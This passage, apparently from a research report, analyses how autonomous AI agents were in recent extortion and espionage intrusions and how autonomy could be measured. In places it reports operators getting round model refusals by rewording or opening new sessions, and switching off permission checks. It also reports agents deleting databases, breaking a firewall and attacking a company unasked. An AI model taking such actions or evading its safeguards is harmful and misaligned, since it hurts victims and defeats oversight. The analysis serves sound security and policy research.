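No comparable test covers negotiation between an extortionist and a victim, but researchers have studied models in ordinary bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in controlled negotiations over several issues at once. Each side cared about some issues more than others, so a good negotiator could concede a minor point to gain a major one.

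Agents that were told what the other side wanted understood it accurately and considered it early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered the other side something it valued without asking for anything important in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements, more than each side's priorities did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

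The agent in the Israeli case showed the first of these abilities when it recognized that the company was willing to bargain. Its advice to call the payment "insurance" was about wording, and the public account does not show the agent offering a lower price in exchange for anything, such as faster payment. This fits the experiment, though one reply is too little to judge an agent's bargaining skill.

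Opening offers influence the final price, which could help an extortionist, who normally names the first figure. An agent that opens with a high demand might do well even if it bargains badly afterwards. But this would only work on victims who intend to pay something, and most do not.

Other research suggests that more capable models negotiate better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models negotiate supply contracts with each other and compared the outcomes with those of a theoretically rational negotiator. The more capable models realized more of the value available in a deal and more reliably avoided contracts that would have left them worse off. This is consistent with Cosentino and colleagues' findings, since a model can avoid bad deals without making clever use of what it knows about the other side.

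Both studies test only part of what an extortion negotiator does. A supplier and a buyer can each gain from a contract, and under the theoretical benchmark, rational negotiators agree within two rounds whenever both can gain. A victim of data theft may gain nothing by paying, so the negotiator has to make the threat believable, prove possession of the files and persuade a frightened or angry manager that paying will help. Negotiating a supply contract requires none of this, and neither study put real money at stake.

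### Access, victim choice and payment

None of these tests covers initial access, but real attacks provide some evidence. In the card-theft campaign, Sela counted 105 attack projects launched between September 10 and 15, 2026, and at least 27 companies compromised to some degree. The agents worked almost entirely unattended and usually gained access in less than a day. So although people did the break-ins for Aur0ra, other agents have broken in without much help, at least against online retailers.

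There is less evidence on whether agents can choose extortion victims. Agents can find vulnerable systems and read a company's accounts, but no published test has involved picking organizations that are both easy to enter and likely to pay. Such a test would be hard to score without real victims.

Collecting payment is the least tested function. Some of it looks easy to automate. A program with the keys to a wallet can send cryptocurrency, and the repeated small transfers in a peeling chain are the kind of work people already script. Cashing out is harder because it may require an exchange account, a false identity or a willing launderer. An operator would also have to trust the agent with the money, and if the agent sends a ransom to the wrong address, nobody can reverse the payment.

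## How existing measures of autonomy treat the remaining human roles

Reports on AI-run extortion rarely include a count of what people did. The most explicit count comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributes the group behind the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002, to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. It wanted intelligence rather than a ransom, so the campaign didn't involve setting a price or negotiating with victims.

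### Anthropic's figures for the espionage campaign

The group first built a program that Anthropic calls a framework. It broke an attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, tracked the results and moved the operation from one phase to the next. A person started the program by entering a target.

Anthropic published three figures on how the work was divided:

- Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently.
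- People contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.
- People had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

The figure of four to six decisions per campaign appears only in the shorter web summary, and "campaign" could mean the whole operation or, more likely, the attack on one organization. In the full report, Anthropic writes that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", and four to six decisions would be very few for an operation against 30 organizations. If the figure is per target, the operators faced at most 120 to 180 such decisions, and probably far fewer, because most of the attacks failed before the later stages.

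The full report describes several of these decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, and made the final choice of what data to take and keep.

Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work, 80 to 90 percent, is harder to interpret. Anthropic based it on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but gave no formula. The estimate cannot be a simple count of requests, because Claude made thousands of them at the operation's peak, and a handful of human decisions would leave its share above 99 percent. (Claude often made several requests per second. The web summary originally said thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) Anthropic must have given human work more weight, or counted many human contributions besides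 the critical decisions.

The two documents also apply the percentage to different things. The full report applies it to "tactical work", which by definition excludes the choice of targets, while the web summary applies it to "the campaign", which should include that choice.

Two worked examples in the full report show how little time the approvals took. In one, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit, using it and exploring the systems behind it. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. People accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time, if the low estimates are paired with each other and the high estimates with each other. That is well below 10 to 20 percent, so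 people presumably did other work outside these examples.

Some of that work was probably checking Claude's results, since five to twenty minutes is little time to validate several hours of work by an unreliable model.

The database example also raises doubts about how much the final approval controlled. Claude downloaded the complete results to a "local system" in the sixth of nine steps, and the operator approved the "final exfiltration targets" only after the ninth. If the local system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network, so the operator was deciding what to keep and could already have used the data to make a threat.

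### Criticism of the figures

Some of the criticism was about evidence. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or how reliable Claude's output was. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others objected to the lack of technical traces. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with partners, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. That partly answers Beaumont, but showing how often people stepped in, as Easterly wanted to know, would require something like a log of the operators' messages.

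In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that a model could have done so much. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users get refusals and nonsense. His question partly misreads the figure, which is Claude's share of the work rather than its success rate, so Claude could have done much of that work badly.

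Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, also found the 90 percent figure hard to accept, because chaining the phases of an attack without human validation remained difficult. She described the operation as "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Her description partly agrees with Anthropic's account, in which people reviewed the results between phases. Her point about difficulty was reasonable in 2025 but is now out of date, because by May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had seen models complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network without help.

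Critics also noted that the attackers relied on existing open-source tools and that few of the attacks succeeded. Both points are relevant to how dangerous the campaign was, but they are little evidence of whether humans or the AI did the work. According to an analysis on Lawfare, the use of open-source tools was to be expected. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the new element was how much the AI drove their coordination.

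Klein's description was more modest than the headline figures. He told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was building the framework, which people had done. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without the system, but said the system still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic had called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". According to the logs, the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that needed no operator could have run overnight, so the operators probably had to be present for at least some of the work.

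### Four ways to measure human involvement

Anthropic's figures correspond to different measures of autonomy, and each measure leaves something out:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Figure for GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Action share | Steps performed by the AI, divided by all steps | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work, by an unstated method |
| Decision points | Number of times the operation waits for a person to choose or approve | Perhaps 4 to 6 per campaign |
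| Time between interventions | How long the agent works before a person next steps in | 2 to 6 hours in the database example |
| Human hours per victim | All human working time, divided by the number of victims | No total published, but 7 to 30 minutes for the two examples combined |

Action share counts every step equally. If an agent performs 600 steps in an operation and a person performs three, the agent's action share is 600/603, or 99.5 percent. That figure is the same whether the person corrected a typing error, restarted a crashed program and supplied a file name, or chose the victim, approved the theft and decided to send the demand.

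The agent's share also depends on what counts as a step. If the agent packed the same 600 steps into 60 scripts and each script counted as one step, its share would fall to 60/63, or 95.2 percent, with no change in what the person did. Failed attempts raise the share because each one counts as a step. An agent that needs nine tries to get a command to work has performed nine steps, while a better agent would have performed one. Most of the commands from Aur0ra's agent failed at first, so its mistakes increase its autonomy by this measure.

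Counting decision points is a better way to find the moments when a person could have stopped the crime, but it misses decisions that the operator made in advance, such as those in GTG-2002's instruction file. An operation could therefore have no decision points because the operator had decided nearly everything beforehand or because they had decided almost nothing. A raw count also gives an approval that the operator clicks through without reading the same weight as a careful refusal.

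Time between interventions shows how long an operator can leave an agent alone, which matters to someone who wants to attack several victims at once. But it also depends on the agent's speed. If a newer model finished GTG-1002's database job in half the time, the interval would drop from 2–6 hours to 1–3 hours, and the agent would look less autonomous even though it had done the same work. Measuring the work done between interventions by how long it would take a human expert avoids this problem. Long gaps can also be misleading because the agent may have finished or got stuck while the operator was asleep.

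Human hours per victim is the measure closest to what a criminal would care about. It includes work outside the victim's network, such as bargaining and laundering, which the other measures usually miss because investigators cannot see it. It also has to include preparation. Suppose, for illustration, that GTG-1002's framework took 300 hours to build. That is 10 hours for each of 30 targets, or 60 hours for each of five successful break-ins. Reusing the framework would lower both figures, so the same setup would look more autonomous with every attack.

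This measure does not account for how important each task is. Ten hours of reformatting files would make up most of the total, while naming a victim, which takes seconds, would barely affect it.

### How a slow human task limits the rest

The number of hours people spend on each victim can be used to estimate how much an agent increases an extortionist's capacity. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

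Suppose a human attacker spends 40 hours breaking into each victim's network and 10 hours bargaining. An agent then cuts the attacker's time on the intrusion by a factor of 20, to 2 hours. Bargaining still takes 10, so the total falls from 50 hours to 12, and the attacker can handle about 4.2 times as many victims.

The general formula is:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the factor by which capacity increases, p is the fraction of the original time spent on work that the agent speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. The part that stays human still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the rest shrinks from p to p/s. Adding the two gives the new time per victim as a fraction of the old, and S is the inverse of that fraction. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

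In the example, p is 40/50, or 0.8, and s is 20. However fast the intrusion becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, because the attacker still spends 10 hours on each victim. Making the intrusion 100 times faster instead of 20 raises capacity only from 4.2 to 4.8 times the original. Halving the bargaining time while the intrusion stays 20 times faster would cut the total to 7 hours and raise capacity to about 7.1 times the original. A gang with fast agents therefore has a strong reason to automate negotiation next, even if the tools for it are mediocre. The gang that told a paying victim it was "too busy currently" may have run into this kind of limit.

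The limit is higher when some victims don't bargain. If only one in five enters talks, bargaining takes an average of 2 hours per victim. Total human work per victim then falls from 42 hours to 4, so capacity rises by a factor of 10.5, with a ceiling of 21. An attacker can also hire a negotiator or refuse to haggle. The formula assumes a fixed amount of human work per victim, which criminals can change.

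Applying the formula to GTG-1002 gives a rough check on Klein's estimate that one person did the work of ten. A tenfold gain is possible only if humans still did at most 10 percent of the original work. If Anthropic's "10 to 20 percent of total effort" refers to that original work, the maximum gain is between fivefold and tenfold, and Klein's estimate is possible only if the human share was 10 percent. However, the two figures may measure different things, and neither seems to include the time spent building the framework.

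### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

Written definitions of autonomy mostly specify which human roles matter rather than counting them. For the US military, that role is choosing the target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

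The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it applies to these cases only by analogy. Its 2023 wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

By this test, GTG-1002's system was semi-autonomous, because a person entered each target. Claude's 80 to 90 percent share of the work doesn't change that classification, because the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to track targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and time its fire.

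JadePuffer was probably semi-autonomous too. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim. The agent decided which databases to delete first, but that resembles ranking targets the operator had already selected. Sysdig described the attack as driven "end-to-end" by a model, which is compatible with that label because the directive classifies a system by who selects the target, regardless of how much the system does afterwards.

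GTG-2002 is harder to classify. A "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and under the directive a general class of targets does not qualify. A rule such as "organizations with vulnerable VPN gateways" describes a general class. The system was therefore autonomous if the operator supplied only criteria like that and Claude attacked whatever matched, but semi-autonomous if the operator picked organizations from Claude's scan results. Anthropic's account does not establish which happened.

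The operator's ability to interrupt Claude would not change the answer, because the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. The test also doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds. The agent that Unit 42 found choosing n8n systems from search results never broke into anything, but it comes closer to the definition of autonomous than GTG-1002's system does.

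The analogy is harder to apply when one target leads to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one under the original order. An extortion agent could face a similar case if it found a login for a customer's network among the first victim's files. The Gentlemen used data from a British consultancy to attack a Turkish company in a similar way. If an agent used such a login without asking a human, it would have selected the second victim itself, and a semi-autonomous system would have become autonomous partway through the operation.

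A system's autonomy also depends on how people choose to use it. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but has needed an operator's consent before striking. It therefore operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could be an autonomous one. Aur0ra's members likewise kept the job of deploying ransomware for themselves.

### Levels based on the user's role

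Researchers on AI agents use broader scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates scales based on how well the agent performs, on the agent's role and on the user's role. The labels can be confusing. On one of these scales, "consultant" means an AI that helps when a person calls on it, while on another it means a person who advises an AI leading the work.

The second of those scales comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and divide it into five levels according to what the user does. (Their "operator" is only the most hands-on kind of user, whereas the operator of an attack could be at any level.)

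| Level | User's role | What the user does | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | Claude's "guidance" to GTG-2002's operator on moving through networks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | Any repairs that GTG-2002's operator made to failing tools |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | Anthropic's later statement that people were "directing operations" in the GTG-2002 case |
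| 4 | Approver | Removes blockers, supplies missing credentials and signs off on important actions | JadePuffer's completion marker, if it was a request for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off-switch | JadePuffer's intrusion, if nobody could redirect the agent |

GTG-2002 probably belongs at level 3 overall, although parts of the campaign may have been lower or higher. The simulated session summary, in which the operator turned off confirmations and told Claude to move straight to the next victim, looks more like level 4. Level 5 is unlikely for either case. Sysdig saw no sign of a person intervening in JadePuffer's intrusion, but level 5 requires that the user have no way to change the agent's course, and an operator who controls the server can usually type a new instruction. JadePuffer therefore fits level 4 better, even if the operator never intervened.

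GTG-1002 falls between levels 3 and 4. The scheduled approvals are typical of level 4, but Anthropic also describes Claude returning to its operators for "further direction", which is closer to level 3.

Level 4 of the scale combines correcting an agent with approving its work, which is a drawback for extortion cases. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so they do accept that a designer can make even a very capable agent ask for approval.

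They also recognize that a higher level does not necessarily mean a higher risk. In their example, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent fails unless its user approves. They argue that the risks are similar if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval. An extortion agent that waits for its operator to click "send" on a finished ransom note is much like that level 4 agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels for companies assessing their own agents, calls for stricter controls at each higher level. That makes sense for a company whose staff want to prevent harm, but a criminal's approval does not protect the victim in the same way.

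Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. This would show which roles an agent needs a person for and which a person fills without being needed. Investigators can rarely tell these apart from the evidence a real attack leaves. However, the user could be another AI, so an agent could remain at level 4 while a program gave every approval and no person took part.

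### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Policy researchers proposed a much stricter standard in March 2026, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. Such an agent must be able to plan and sustain attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision, at the scale of about ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to $1 million. It must also be able to set up its own infrastructure, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. The standard concerns what the agent can do, so an operator could still choose to do some of this work.

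Neither extortion case comes close to meeting this standard. People directed GTG-2002's campaign, and there is no evidence that Claude ran the servers or handled money. JadePuffer's operator provided the servers, and the agent got in through a flaw that had gone unpatched for more than a year. By Klein's estimate, GTG-1002 may have done the work of ten people, but it depended on human approvals. Unlike the Pentagon's definition, this standard covers the beginning and end of an extortion operation, so an agent that could not obtain money would fall short however well it hacked.

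AI developers, by contrast, set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems "without human intervention", as OpenAI put it in August 2026. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets "from only a high-level goal", according to IT Brief New Zealand.

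The second route explicitly allows a person to name the victim and the purpose, and the model still counts as Critical if it works out the rest. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target.

Neither GTG-2002 nor JadePuffer demonstrates a Critical capability. GTG-2002's operator supplied detailed methods as well as a goal, and Anthropic describes scanning for vulnerable VPNs rather than a new strategy against hardened targets. JadePuffer's agent relied on a known flaw, a default password and a database login that Sysdig did not see it steal. But these attacks show only what the models did, and a model might be capable of much more than a careless operator asks of it.

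The thresholds may also be changing. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might meet the Critical level. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below. The company was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

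Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise sets levels for "high-impact capabilities" of models. Version 3.1, published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels. These prompt an assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is still below a Critical Capability Level. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update also requires stronger security against misuse.

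This framework rates Google's models by the harm they could enable, so it would not classify either attack as autonomous or not. GTG-2002 used Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has identified JadePuffer's model. A similar attack with a Google model could still be evidence of what that model can do. The operator's involvement would not make the model rate as less dangerous, since misuse normally involves a person who has chosen to do harm.

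## Whether the remaining roles should count against autonomy

When JadePuffer became news in July 2026, some coverage left out the operator. According to Biometric Update's *Agentic ransomware attacks show LLM ‘narrating its own intent the entire way’*, nobody has to tell JadePuffer to attack, "because it tells itself".

Two people at security companies objected to this kind of reading. Juraj Janosik, vice president of AI at ESET, agreed that the case showed AI automating more of an attack than just the encryption. But he told Hindustan Times that there was no evidence the agent had chosen the target, set the scope or started the operation. He thought a person had most likely made those decisions and supplied the motive.

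Aaron Walton of Expel was more worried about the effects of the coverage. In comments that Scholes published, he pointed out that Sysdig had named the operator JadePuffer, while secondhand reports used the name for the agent. He feared that people would blame language models instead of the criminals who use them, and believe that agents choose their own targets. In his view, criminals still direct these attacks and the authorities can hold them to account.

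Janosik's point is well supported for the choice of victim, because Clark also said that a person made that choice. The support is weaker for the scope, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions.

Walton considered the operator unskilled because nobody had made sure that the agent kept the decryption key or gave the operator's own payment address. Those lapses suggest an amateur, but they also suggest that the operator was barely supervising the agent. Such a person is to blame for the attack but did not control much of it.

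Both men were mostly discussing who is responsible, but "autonomous" can also mean that the agent needed no help. A human role may matter a great deal to one of these questions and hardly at all to the other.

### Choosing the victim

By choosing the victim, the operator decides who gets hurt. If JadePuffer's operator had named another company, the same agent would presumably have wrecked that company's database instead. Naming a hospital rather than a furniture shop may put lives at risk, and that decision is the operator's however skilled the agent is. On this argument, the operation should be attributed to the person who picked the victim, however little they did afterwards.

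In opportunistic crime, though, choosing targets can take almost no judgment. An operator who takes the first ten names from a scan decides who will be harmed, but does so arbitrarily, and an agent can easily take over that choice. Unit 42 thinks the operator in its case let the agent narrow down the targets, probably to save computing costs, and credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high for a session in which the agent probed about 40 systems, but the agent evidently didn't need a person to pick vulnerable systems from a list.

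A broader objection is that every tool in a crime has a user with a goal. If that ruled out autonomy, no criminal's agent could count as autonomous, and the word would not distinguish JadePuffer from an attack that somebody typed by hand.

But some attacks have no such user. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, says that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves in the summer of 2026 and tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently without a deliberate aim. Somebody presumably started those agents, but the summary doesn't indicate that anyone wanted Hugging Face attacked. Janosik and Walton are therefore right to distinguish criminals who misuse an agent from an agent that attacks when nobody asked it to. But the distinction doesn't help much in comparing extortion cases, because in nearly all of them somebody wanted the money.

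### Correcting the agent

If an attack succeeds only because an expert keeps repairing the agent's mistakes, the agent has not replaced the expert. Claude sometimes invented credentials during the 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic similarly called such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. UA.News' *Google reports likely first fully automated AI cyberattack* uses the same criterion in its coverage of Google's discovery of exploit_agent. It says that even the most advanced models had previously needed specialists to guide them or correct their errors.

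How much the remaining human roles count against autonomy depends on how often the agent needs help and whether the help takes skill. Sela reports that in the card-theft campaign against online retailers, the operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions with the agent that coordinated the attacks. That is about 7.5 prompts per session, and only a few per target.

Many of the prompts required little expertise. The operator told the agent to read a report on a site's weaknesses and get started, or asked whether the report contained anything worth pursuing. In asking that, the operator relied more on the agent's judgment than on their own. Other prompts took some knowledge, such as one objecting to where the agent had placed code in a web page. A second AI system in the same campaign needed even less attention. It received a website and an objective, then ran for hours until it succeeded,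 ran out of time or the operator stopped it.

In the JadePuffer case, the answer differs between the intrusion and the extortion. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, took the case as a sign that ransomware no longer requires skill, according to ITPro. That seems about right for the intrusion, which worked even though Walton thought the operator looked like an amateur. It does not hold for the extortion, where the agent needed correction and apparently got none.

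### Approving each step

An operation that came to light in October 2026 had much closer supervision. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes records that the security company SOCRadar studied on an exposed server, which held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. The attackers were affiliates of the ransomware groups The Gentlemen and INC, and they targeted an estimated 62 organizations. A human operator wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion. SOCRadar called this structure "AI-executed, human-approved".

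This is as strong a case as any for a high action share coexisting with real human control, because the operator saw what was about to happen and could have stopped it each time. Someone who approves each step of a theft also has little basis for claiming that the agent went too far.

However, an operator who does not want to approve each step can often turn approvals off by changing a setting, as the operator in Unit 42's case did by removing the permission checks from four AI coding tools. The affiliates' review of every step therefore shows how they preferred to work, but not whether the agent could have managed without them.

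The reviews may also have included some real corrections. The operators logged mixed results against corporate security products. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it instead of switching to another model. A count of rejected steps would help show how much of the reviewing was correction, but The Hacker News doesn't give one.

### Negotiating and cashing out

Human involvement in negotiation and laundering is a stronger reason to consider an operation less autonomous than human approval is, because these roles limit what a gang can earn. They also make the gang easier for police to trace. A negotiator leaves messages, a launderer may need an account at an exchange, and either can lead investigators to the rest of the group.

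The harm starts before anyone asks for money, though. Once an attacker has copied a hospital's patient records, the patients have lost their privacy, even if no demand follows. JadePuffer's agent deleted whole databases although its operator probably had no way of collecting a ransom. Some damage may also be unintended. Help Net Security reports that during an intrusion into an Australian energy utility by a suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen, Claude edited a firewall's configuration and uploaded the new version, after which the firewall became unreachable.

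Criminals who never get paid will presumably give up, so a shortage of negotiators may eventually prevent some thefts as well. But a drop in the number of attacks wouldn't show that a person carried out any particular one. Finding the launderer doesn't show this either, just as catching the man who sold the stolen silver doesn't show who broke into the house.

### The comparison with human affiliates

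Human affiliates also leave much of the crime to others. In The Gentlemen, for example, other people choose the targets and negotiate. Yet people still say the affiliate carried out the intrusion. Baciu writes that a 3AM affiliate "breached" the British schools, even though nobody knows who chose them or who would have negotiated. If a person who is given a target and leaves the bargaining to someone else still counts as having carried out the intrusion, it is hard to see why an agent should not.

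The comparison is weakest where affiliates act for reasons of their own:

- **They can refuse.** An affiliate who won't attack a hospital will probably still refuse the next day, and might talk to the police. Claude's refusal in one of the suspected Gentlemen affiliate's intrusions lasted only until the operator opened a new session. The card thief got around refusals by newer models by using an older one. An agent's refusal can stop an attack, but the operator has cheap ways to try again.
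- **They bear risk.** An affiliate can go to prison or lose a share of the ransom to a dishonest partner, and so has reason to be careful. An agent faces neither. Aur0ra's operator had to tell the agent to use quieter methods, which an affiliate worried about arrest might have done unprompted.
- **They want money.** Someone who expects 90 percent of a ransom has a strong reason to check that the victim can pay it and that the decryption key exists. JadePuffer's agent apparently checked neither. Wanting money is no guarantee of competence, since human-run groups have also released ransomware with broken encryption, but it does give a person a reason to look.

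The first two differences matter mainly for blame and deterrence, and they don't make the agent's work inside a network any less its own. The third affects the result, because an agent without a stake in the ransom may complete every technical step of an extortion that cannot produce a payment.

An affiliate can carry out an intrusion with little autonomy, for example by attacking an assigned company with the group's tools and following its manual. The comparison with affiliates therefore supports saying that an agent carried out the intrusion, but it doesn't show how autonomously the agent acted. It also doesn't support saying that the agent ran the extortion, because people don't usually say that of an affiliate whose administrator handles the victim and the money.

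### Removing the person from one role

Another way to weigh a role is to imagine the same attack without the person who filled it, with the agent doing whatever it can in that role and everything else unchanged. The attack might then fail, slow down, hit a different victim, or go ahead and earn nothing.

No investigator has run such a test on these cases. The results below are inferences from the published evidence.

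| Role without a person | Most likely result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | The attack never starts | A person provided the servers for JadePuffer |
| Target choice | The victim changes | An agent dropped Langflow and chose n8n systems instead |
| Correction | The attack slows, and fails against harder targets | The card-theft agents needed a few prompts per target, and Aur0ra's agent got stuck on some tasks |
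| Approval | The attack continues, perhaps faster and with more mistakes | Operators can switch off permission checks |
| Negotiation | The attack earns less, or nothing | An agent advised the attackers of the Israeli company, but people probably sent the messages |
| Cash-out | The attack earns nothing | No published case shows an agent collecting or laundering a ransom |

Much of the setup, which looks like the most important role in this table, happens only once. Clark thinks the changes between JadePuffer's two attacks fit an operator investing in reusable tools. The second ransomware program could label each campaign and came with a separate tool for making keys. Once such tools exist, the next attack needs much less preparation. An operator could also buy them ready-made, although by August 2026 ZeroFox had not seen anyone selling packaged kits for attacks by agents.

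It is uncertain whether the attack needed a person to choose its targets. The agent's own choices led to no break-ins and some of the operator's manual attacks succeeded, but the manual attacks used different software flaws. The agent might well have got in somewhere if it had used a flaw that didn't depend on unusual settings, and the victim would have been whoever owned that system.

JadePuffer's first attack comes close to a real trial of the last row, since probably nobody had arranged to collect the money.

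Investigators would struggle to apply the test more strictly because the roles overlap. An operator who reviews each step may also catch errors, so removing approval could remove correction too. An attack that would still work with either role removed might fail with both removed.

### Which roles count for which purpose

An operation can reasonably count as autonomous for one purpose and not for another. The choice of label matters most when it has consequences, such as a halt to AI training, a forecast of crime or a conviction.

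A rule that halts AI training when a model becomes too dangerous has to depend on what the model could do in anyone's hands. Under such a rule, a human naming a company and clicking "approve" should not count against the model's autonomy, because any criminal can do both. OpenAI's framework already works this way in part, since a model can reach its Critical level while a person supplies the overall goal.

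Researchers have proposed a much higher standard, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, which must also obtain its own servers and money. They accept that weaker agents can also change cybersecurity, but chose this threshold because such an agent could keep operating after its owner had lost control of it. Setup and money clearly matter to that danger, because an agent that needs a person to rent its servers may stop when the person stops paying.

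For misuse, the same threshold would come too late. Criminals already have servers, wallets and launderers, so a model that can do everything else gives them nearly all the benefit. A misuse threshold should therefore allow the model any help that an unskilled criminal could provide. Of the remaining roles, only skilled correction should count against autonomy, because an unskilled criminal cannot provide it.

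Real attacks are also poor evidence for such a trigger, because they show what one operator got from a model, usually after its release. A developer could run the removal test in a laboratory before release, giving the model a goal and some servers but no expert advice.

A forecaster estimating this kind of crime should consider how much scarce human time each attack takes. A quick choice of victim therefore matters little, and setup matters only to the extent that criminals have to repeat it.

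Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular argues in Information Security Buzz that JadePuffer's techniques were old and that the real change is "the economics of who gets attacked". He says neglected systems that were not worth a human attacker's time become worth attacking when an agent can do it for pennies. "Pennies" is an exaggeration if the card-theft campaign is typical, because its operator's own review put the cost of a completed scan at between about $3 and $79, but those costs are still low enough to support his argument.

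Forecasters also have to specify what they are counting. Negotiation and laundering hardly limit the number of break-ins or stolen records in the short run, but they may limit ransoms more than anything the agent does. JadePuffer's first attack, for example, probably earned nothing but still destroyed databases, so a forecaster who treated it as a failure because of the missing ransom would overlook that damage.

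Even a brief role can be enough for legal responsibility, because courts consider what a person knew, intended and agreed to. Conspiracy law can reach people who never touched a victim's network. AI Shield Daily (2026) reported that in April 2026, a ransomware negotiator in Florida who was supposed to be working for victims pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort. He had given the BlackCat gang information such as his clients' insurance policy limits.

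For the same reason, the fact that an agent took 99 percent of the actions gives its operator no obvious defense. Choosing the victim, approving the theft and asking for the money all point to intent, and a single instruction may be enough to show it. Walton is right that talk of AI attackers can distract from the operator's intent, but calling an intrusion autonomous doesn't have to excuse anyone. A person who releases a computer worm is responsible for releasing it even though nobody controls it afterwards.

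Legal responsibility is harder to settle when the agent causes damage that the operator did not order. If JadePuffer's operator asked only for encryption and the agent decided to delete the databases, a court might have to consider whether the operator foresaw the deletion or recklessly ignored the risk. The same question would arise about the Australian firewall change if the operator had not asked for it. In such cases, the agent's independence does matter legally, and the operator's instructions would be the most important evidence.
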